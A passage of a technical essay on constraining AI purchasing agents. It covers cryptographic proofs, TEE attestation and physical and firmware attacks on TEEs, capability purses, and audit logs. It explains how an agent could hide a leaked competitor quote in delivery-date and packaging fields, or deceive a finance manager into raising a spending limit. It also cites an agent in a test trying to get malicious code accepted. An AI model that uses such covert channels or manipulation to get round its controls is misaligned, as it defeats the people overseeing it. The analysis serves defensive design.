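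That circuit has only 531 equations. Computing a SHA-256 hash inside such a circuit usually takes tens of thousands, so the prototype probably computes the plan's hash outside the proof. If so, the proof includes the hash but doesn't show that the hashed plan satisfies the policy.

Even a perfect proof of authorization doesn't show what happened next. The agent's software could get approval for one order and send another, or the balance could fall between the check and the payment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat this as a structural limit, since the prover finishes before the action takes place. The safest arrangement is for the component that checks the proof to carry out exactly the order it checked, using a current balance.

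### Valid proofs about false data

Suppose the account contains only 8,000 euros. A hijacked agent can commit to a balance of 50,000 and correctly prove that a payment of 40,000 from that balance would leave enough. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap and considers it a more serious limit on such systems than the computation the proofs require.

The simplest remedy is for the bank to sign the commitment to the balance. The policy service then has to trust the bank to keep accurate records and protect its signing key, but it doesn't have to trust the agent. Gopalakrishna prefers to run the prover next to the bank's data, which also requires the bank's cooperation but keeps the agent from learning the balance.

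A signed limit is easier to trust than a signed balance, because the owner sets the limit. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a design in which the user signs a mandate containing a limit, and the agent proves that the price is within that limit without revealing either. A supplier could use such a proof to check that the valve order was authorised without learning the 42-euro figure.

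*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) extends signed data to facts from several sources. In one example, an agent must collect signed statements from the test system, the code-review system and a security scanner before it can deploy new software. Each statement includes an identifier for that specific request and an expiry time. The agent delivers the statements, which it can't forge, to a central hub. The hub checks the signatures and then applies a fixed rule, such as requiring at least two approvals and no critical vulnerabilities.

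Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, signed statements reveal the facts to the hub. A signature identifies who made a statement but doesn't establish that it is true, so an attacker who takes over the scanner can get dangerous software approved. A fact can also change before the statement expires. Shorter expiry times reduce this risk but make the agent collect its evidence more often.

### Authenticated web sessions

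Most websites don't sign their data in a way that third parties can verify. Over an ordinary encrypted connection, a visitor to a bank's website can tell that a page came from the bank but can't prove it to anyone else. Both ends of the connection share the same keys, so the visitor could have forged the page.

A Web Proof adds a notary to the visitor's side of the connection. The visitor and the notary use multi-party computation to run that side together, so neither can complete the session alone. The notary signs a commitment to the session without seeing its contents. Later, the visitor can reveal the line with an account balance and keep the password hidden. The checker has to trust the website and the notary, since a notary that colluded with the agent's host could certify an invented session. Splitting the notary's role among several organisations makes such collusion harder.

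| Evidence for the committed value | Whom the checker has to trust | Does the source have to change anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature from the issuer | The issuer and its protection of the key | Yes |
| Notarised web session | The website and the notary | No |
| Program in a trusted execution environment | The source, the program, the hardware maker and whoever has physical access | No |

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to whole agents, using "verifiable execution traces" (VET). Each agent has an identity document that lists its model and tools and how to verify each. As the agent works, its host collects proofs that particular requests to the model and tools received particular replies. A verifier checks that the proofs are valid and that the steps fit together, so the host can't simply invent a decision and attribute it to the agent.

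Their demonstration, VeriTrade, is a trading agent. It gets public market data through a proxy in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which adds little delay. Its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 contain a secret access key, so they use a notary that never sees the key. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with the notary, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also used the TEE proxy.

Notarised sessions slow down as a conversation grows, because each request repeats the earlier messages. Across five models, a notarised call took 16% to 77% longer than a direct call for the first message, and 1.9 to 7.9 times as long by the 32nd. Four of the five models were more than three times slower by then, although Grigor and colleagues describe the slowdown as typically below three times. They suggest summarising older messages to keep requests short.

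A notarised session shows what the model provider's server returned, but not which weights produced the answer. FlashProve addresses that problem. The host can also run the agent twenty times and publish only the trade it likes. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't guarantee freshness, so a host can reuse an old proof.

### What a TEE reports

A TEE can run the agent's software, the notary or the prover on a machine whose operator the user doesn't fully trust. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how attestation works for AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine:

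1. As the virtual machine starts, it requests a report from a separate security processor inside the chip.
2. The report contains a measurement of the machine's initial memory, its configuration and the version of the chip's firmware.
3. The security processor usually signs the report with a key unique to that chip and firmware version.
4. The user checks the signature against certificates from AMD and compares the measurement with the expected one.

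Running code in a TEE adds little delay. In the VET tests, TEE proxies made calls to models about 1% to 20% slower. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model inside a TEE takes at most about 1.3 times as long as usual, a far smaller overhead than FlashProve's.

A TEE's measurement describes the program when it starts, not everything it does afterwards. Like a proof of which model ran, the TEE's report stays valid even if the agent obeys a hidden instruction. The agent may also acquire new tools without changing the measured code. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) therefore puts a hash of the permitted tools in the agent's certificate, and the agent loses access if its current tools don't match the hash. Checking a certificate takes about 97 microseconds, while a more private version with zero-knowledge proofs takes 13.8 milliseconds.

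A TEE can also help close the source-integrity gap by showing which program created a commitment. Gopalakrishna binds the TEE's report to the proof. The report includes a hash of the commitment, the rule, the nonce and the order, and the proof depends on a hash of the report, so an attacker can't combine a genuine report with someone else's proof. So far, he has tested this only with a mock attestation authority, whose key anyone can work out.

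The host could still feed the program false data. To prevent this, the program has to open its own encrypted connection to the bank from inside the TEE. The information it uses to recognise the bank must be part of the measured code, or the host could redirect the program to an impostor.

### Attacks on TEEs

All these guarantees depend on the chip keeping its keys secret. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two physical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots.

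Current server TEEs produce the same ciphertext whenever they encrypt the same data at the same address. TEE.fail, a side-channel attack, observes the encrypted data passing to and from memory and uses these repetitions to extract secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses refer to the same physical memory and exploits the overlap. On Intel's SGX and TDX, an attacker can use such methods to steal the attestation key and forge reports. A complete fix requires changes to the hardware.

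Until then, Sakurai proposes checking who runs the machine. A cloud provider signs the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the user compares this identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. This prevents an attacker from passing off a tampered server at home as one in the provider's data centre. The check takes about 5 milliseconds.

This doesn't help if the organisation that signed the identifier is the attacker. In the valve purchase, the owner of the rented server may be hostile and can open the case. The company would have to trust the data centre to guard its machines, which is part of what it wanted a TEE to avoid. The TEE could still protect the agent from an administrator who has only remote access.

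Shen and Qin used only software to extract the secret seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. These chips derive their signing keys by hashing the seed repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. This prevents someone who steals an old version's key from calculating a newer one, but anyone with the seed can calculate the keys for every version.

Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the security processor. They then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses, which store permanent settings, to recover the seed. An attacker with the seed can forge a valid report for any firmware version, including one that fixes the original flaw. The attack requires control of the server's software and firmware, which a hostile host has. They demonstrated it on Milan, not on later generations.

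### Checks before an action and logs after it

A proof can stop a bad payment only if somebody checks it before the payment goes out. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) describes a certificate that contains the proposed action, the policy's identifier and a proof. The system that receives the certificate rejects the action if the proof fails.

Every route to the action has to include this check. If the purchasing agent still has the company's old payment login, it can bypass the policy service and pay directly. Gopalakrishna's gateway therefore refuses any governed action that arrives without a proof, but it can't protect a payment system that can be reached another way.

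His gateway also keeps a log in which each entry's hash includes the previous one:

> h_i = SHA-256(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

The symbol ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined. If someone changes an entry from March, the later hashes no longer match. Whoever controls the whole log could recalculate those hashes, so the auditor needs a copy of a recent hash from another source.

The chain also can't reveal a payment that nobody recorded. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) includes the risk of missing entries as a term in its security bound. The log can be complete if only one component holds the credentials needed to act, because every action then has to go through that component. The auditor still has to trust it to record what it does.

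A log is most useful for attacks that a simple rule can't recognise. Zhou's tests included attacks in which hostile text corrupted an agent's answers or planted phishing links without changing its tools. The log made these attacks traceable afterwards but couldn't block them. In the valve purchase, an auditor with such a log could find the supplier's page that misled the agent, but only after the bank had sent the 40,000 euros.

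## Using the three together in one transaction, and what they still leave open

To stop more bad payments before the money goes, the company can combine all three kinds of tool and let its finance program, which is ordinary software, hold everything the language model shouldn't see. The purchase could then go like this:

1. *Grant.* Before the agent reads any supplier's page, the finance program gives it a revocable purse. The purse makes one payment of up to 45,000 euros, to one of a dozen suppliers the company has approved. The finance program keeps the company's share of the signing key.
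2. *Price test.* The agent picks a supplier, whose agent gives it a capability for one price test. The finance program enters 42, the supplier's software enters 37, and an MPC protocol answers that the two ranges overlap. The agents then bargain and settle on 40 euros a valve.
3. *Payment.* The agent asks the purse to pay 40,000 euros. The finance program checks the price against its limit and proves to the outside policy service that at least 5,000 euros will remain, using a balance that the bank has signed. The service adds its part of the signature, and the bank pays.

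All these parts exist separately, but nobody appears to have tested them together. Each adversary still has something to try:

| Adversary | Grant | Price test | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text | Nothing, since the agent has read none | Steer the agent to a worse supplier on the list | Provoke a refused payment |
| Misbehaving agent | Share the purse with a helper | Waste the test, or reveal rivals' quotes while bargaining | Pay up to 42 euros for valves worth less |
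| Hostile host | Copy the agent's references | Read the agent's messages and bargain in its place | Make any payment the purse allows |
| Hostile counterpart | Nothing, since it has no access yet | Enter a false minimum, or take the answer and disconnect | Take the money and send bad valves |

The host's row covers the case where only the agent runs on the rented server. If the finance program runs there too, the host can read the limit of 42 and use the company's share of the key without going through the purse. It could then send 45,000 euros, with a valid proof, to any account unless the policy service also checks the payee.

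The purse's ceiling is deliberately loose because an agent that learned a tighter one, such as 42,000 euros, could divide it by 1,000 to find the secret limit. The finance program's price check could also leak the limit, because an agent could try one amount after another and see which ones fail. The purse should therefore close after the first refusal, although this lets a hostile page stop the purchase by provoking a single bad request.

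### One capability for one price test

The price test needs both a capability and MPC. A capability to read the supplier's minimum once would reveal it at once, and MPC without a limit on runs would reveal it in ten, as in the earlier search for a floor between 0 and 1,023. The supplier can instead hand out an object that runs the protocol a single time:

```
make_price_test(floor):
    used = false
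    object test:
        run(buyer):
            if used: refuse
            used = true
            return compare_by_mpc(buyer, floor)
    return test
```

The variable `used` stays on the supplier's machine, so copying the reference doesn't give the buyer a second test. After q yes-or-no answers, there are at most 2^q different sets of answers, and the buyer can name one floor for each. If all N possible floors were equally likely at the start,

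> chance of naming the right floor ≤ 2^q / N

With 1,024 possible floors, one test gives the buyer at most a 0.2% chance and three tests 0.8%.

The object sets `used` before the protocol starts. If it counted only completed runs, a dishonest buyer could get an answer, disconnect before the run finished, and ask again. Setting `used` first also means that an honest buyer whose connection fails loses its only test.

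The limit doesn't cover the bargaining that follows, in which every counter-offer still reveals some information. The protocol could avoid this by drawing a price at random from the whole-euro amounts acceptable to both sides, here 37 to 42. A buyer that sees 40 can't be sure of the supplier's minimum, whereas splitting the difference would have revealed it exactly. The buyer still gets a hint, because a price of 40 is twice as likely if the minimum is 40, which leaves three possible prices, as it is if the minimum is 37, which leaves six.

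### AP3

Silence Laboratories proposes a partly similar combination, the Agent Privacy-Preserving Protocol (AP3). According to the company's *Introducing AP3*, agents from different organisations compute jointly by MPC, a trusted execution environment attests that the computation ran correctly, and the results can feed into payment protocols such as AP2, in which an agent's payments depend on signed mandates. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* lists forged mandates and coerced agents among AP2's weaknesses.

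Much of AP3 is still a plan. The roadmap in LF Decentralized Trust Labs' *Agent Privacy Preserving Protocol (AP3)* puts private pricing and the link to payments in a second phase, and formal verification of the protocol in a third. According to PyPI's *ap3-functions*, the released software offers one operation, private set intersection, which finds the items common to two lists. A bank could use it to check its customers against another organisation's sanctions list.

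Set intersection would be a poor substitute for the price test. If the buyer entered every whole-euro price up to 42 and the supplier entered every one from 37 up, the intersection would be 37 to 42, and whichever side received it would learn the other's exact limit.

No independent security test of AP3 appears to have been published. *Silence Laboratories wins Accenture Tech Next Challenge 2026* (Pande, 2026), published on the company's own site, reports that AP3 won a prize, but a product competition doesn't establish that the cryptography or the code is sound.

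### Secrets hidden in permitted outputs

Even if every component works, the agent has to send an order, which can carry a hidden message. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The customer can use wrong results as evidence for a complaint, but will usually see no sign that the service has leaked the data to the program's owner.

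The service could leak the data by writing it to its owner's file or sending a message, and a capability system can block both by withholding the references. But the service's owner also has to receive a copy of the bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. It can also alternate between heavy and light computing, which another program on the same machine can detect as changes in speed. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel and the changes in speed a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

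The valve order is a permitted channel that can also leak information. Suppose the agent may choose among 32 delivery dates and four kinds of packaging, which gives 128 combinations, enough to encode any whole number from 0 to 127. The supplier's page contains a hidden instruction to reveal the lowest competing quote, which is 39 euros. Since 39 = 9·4 + 3, the agent picks date 9 and packaging 3, counting from zero. The order still goes to an approved supplier at an acceptable price, and the proof that it follows the spending rule is valid.

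Lampson's remedy is "masking", in which the customer decides everything the service puts into such channels. He points out that industrial purchase orders already work this way, though he admits that letting customers write their own bills sounds absurd. The customer calculates the price from the vendor's published terms, and the vendor can reject the order. In the valve purchase, the finance program could fix the date and packaging before the agent sees any quotes, but the agent could not then accept a better date if a supplier offered one.

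The system must also enforce limits on covert channels, for example by slowing the program down to a fixed pace. An agent that can send its order at any minute within an hour has 60 choices, so its timing can carry almost six bits. The finance program can prevent this by always sending orders at noon. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing such channels seems to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty". Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit how much can leak. If an order allows two delivery dates and one kind of packaging, its fields could carry one bit.

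Free text is much harder to limit. A message with 20 places where either of two words would sound natural can carry 20 bits, and no single word would trigger a filter.

### Influence through permitted messages

The agent can also use its messages openly, to persuade. Suppose it can't change the 42-euro limit but can write to the finance manager, who can change it. It tells her that steel prices have risen and that no supplier will accept less than 44. If she believes it and raises the limit, every later check passes.

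In capability terms, the agent has no permission to change the limit, but it has some authority to do so through the manager. Nobody can determine what she will do as they can by reading the purse's code, so the only safe assumption is that the agent could get her to do anything she is able to do. An agent in AISI's cyber test took the same route when it tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

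A company might narrow the channel by replacing free text with a form that has fields for the new price and a link to the supplier's signed quote, or by sending requests to a second person who looks up steel prices independently. Either would make a false story less effective, but a form might have no field for an honest warning that the manager needs.

The same problem arises between agents, where one with few powers can send a persuasive message to one with many. Labels and fixed formats, like those that stopped planted instructions from passing between CaMeL agents, help if both agents run on systems that enforce them, but the supplier's agent isn't required to run on such a system.

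### Grants that add up, and knowledge that stays

Each supplier is allowed only one price test. If ten of the dozen suppliers are secretly working together, each can enter a different minimum and tell the others the answer, so the group can search for the buyer's limit as one supplier could with ten tests. Six suppliers would be enough to find a limit between 0 and 63 euros.

The buyer can put all its price tests behind one shared counter, but if the limit is three, for example, it can test only three suppliers. It also has to recognise beforehand that the separate tests reveal the same secret, which is harder when the grants are less alike. For example, if one agent can read competitors' quotes but has no outside contacts, and another can write to suppliers but has no access to the quotes, each grant is harmless until the two agents share a notes file.

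AgentCap blocks combinations of grants that its policy forbids, but somebody has to list those combinations. Twenty grants form 190 pairs, which a person could review in a day or two, but more than a million combinations of any size. A more general method, from the object-capability rules, is to keep agents apart unless a chain of references has to join them. In Lampson's version, if a confined program calls an untrusted program, that program must be confined too. Both methods are harder to apply when agents are useful mainly because they work together.

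Revoking the agent's references after the purchase doesn't erase the quotes it has read. Lampson therefore requires a confined program to be memoryless, so that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The company can do this by deleting its agent and starting a fresh one for each purchase, but it then loses whatever the old one had learned about valves. It can't delete the supplier's agent, which now holds the information that the buyer was willing to pay at least 40 euros. That information stays useful until prices change, and the company can't replace it as it could a stolen key.

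### The agoric argument

So far, the company has been trying to limit one agent. Some of the people who developed object capabilities wanted a whole economy of programs that belong to different owners and restrain each other. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, call such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace.

In their design, software objects buy and sell services, including processor time and memory. Capability security provides something like property rights, since objects gain access only by consent. Charging for resources deals with another kind of abuse. Many operating systems give each running process an equal turn on the processor, so a program that splits into nine processes gets 90% of the time when its only competitor runs as one. If processes have to pay for their turns, splitting brings no advantage, and an object can get more only by providing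 something that others will pay for.

Miller and Drexler write that "security rests on inabilities". Human law can usually only punish a theft, whereas a computer system can make some thefts impossible. The argument is attractive for AI because a correctly written purse blocks the same payments whether its holder is a ten-line script or a system far more intelligent than its owner.

Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, an update of a book written with Miller and Christine Peterson, applies the argument to a world that people share with advanced AI. Duettmann expects people and machines to want different things, and proposes rules under which they deal with each other only voluntarily, since people tend to accept only exchanges they expect to benefit from. People already live among companies and states far more powerful than any individual, and they restrain these by dividing power among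 them.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann call civilization a superintelligence already. They would rather strengthen its voluntary exchanges than replace them with a machine designed around a fixed goal. They put computer security first, because an AI has no need to trade with others if it can break into their machines.

Experiments support part of this argument. Miller and Drexler cite laboratory auctions in which people who could communicate only through bids and acceptances quickly reached the prices that economic theory predicts. Spencer Star got similar efficiency from simple programs. These experiments show that traders don't need much intelligence to make a market work, but they did not test whether a market can restrain a participant much more intelligent than the rest.

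*Uphold Voluntarism*, the book's chapter on digital defence, reports that a team of professional testers attacked seL4 and made no progress towards an exploitable flaw. That supports the claim that a small foundation can be secure. The chapter also warns that a manufacturer could build a backdoor into the hardware, whereas the kernel's proof assumes that the hardware has none.

### Objections to the agoric argument

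One reader of the book objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans, which have little to offer human society. The usual reply is comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at everything can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or check 1,000 invoices, while a person can write one report or check 50 invoices. If the person spends an hour checking invoices, the AI saves three minutes, enough to write five reports. The person could have written only one report in that hour, so both gain if the AI gives the person between one and five reports in exchange.

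The principle is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can earn a living. An hour of the person's work is worth at most three minutes of the AI's time. If running the AI costs one euro an hour, the person can earn at most five cents an hour. If arranging the work takes the AI more than three minutes, there is no trade.

Peterson and colleagues take this possibility seriously and suggest that people could live off capital instead. They propose gradually distributing tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space. That would help only if much more powerful systems continued to respect those rights.

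The same reader also doubted that voluntary trades are safe, because people make systematic mistakes about what is good for them. A capability system checks that the finance manager agreed to a deal but not that she understood it, and a very persuasive AI could find offers that she would accept and later regret. The book suggests that people could have their own AI negotiators, which could help, but a person would need to know that the negotiator was loyal and competent. The reader argued that anyone who could reliably tell which trades are good for humans would have solved key parts of the alignment problem, which the voluntary approach was supposed to avoid.

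Software rules also can't stop someone from seizing the machines that run them. *Iterate the Game*, the book's last chapter, admits that its proposal for physical enforcement departs from its general preference for unplanned order. Peterson and colleagues describe a network of defence systems that watch each other and together hold an effective monopoly of force. For this to work, the watchers must not collude, and none may become strong enough to defeat the others. They accept that voluntary rules could break down if one participant grew almost as large as the rest of the world combined. The rules of a capability system don't prevent a participant from reaching that size through honest trade.

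Finally, most of the world's computers don't run on such foundations. Peterson and colleagues expect that even a disastrous breach would lead companies to spend more on familiar methods that don't work, because those count as best practice. They hope that secure systems can grow alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers did with mainframes. They named six projects attempting this, including seL4, Capsicum and CHERI, but industry had not widely adopted any of them when they wrote.
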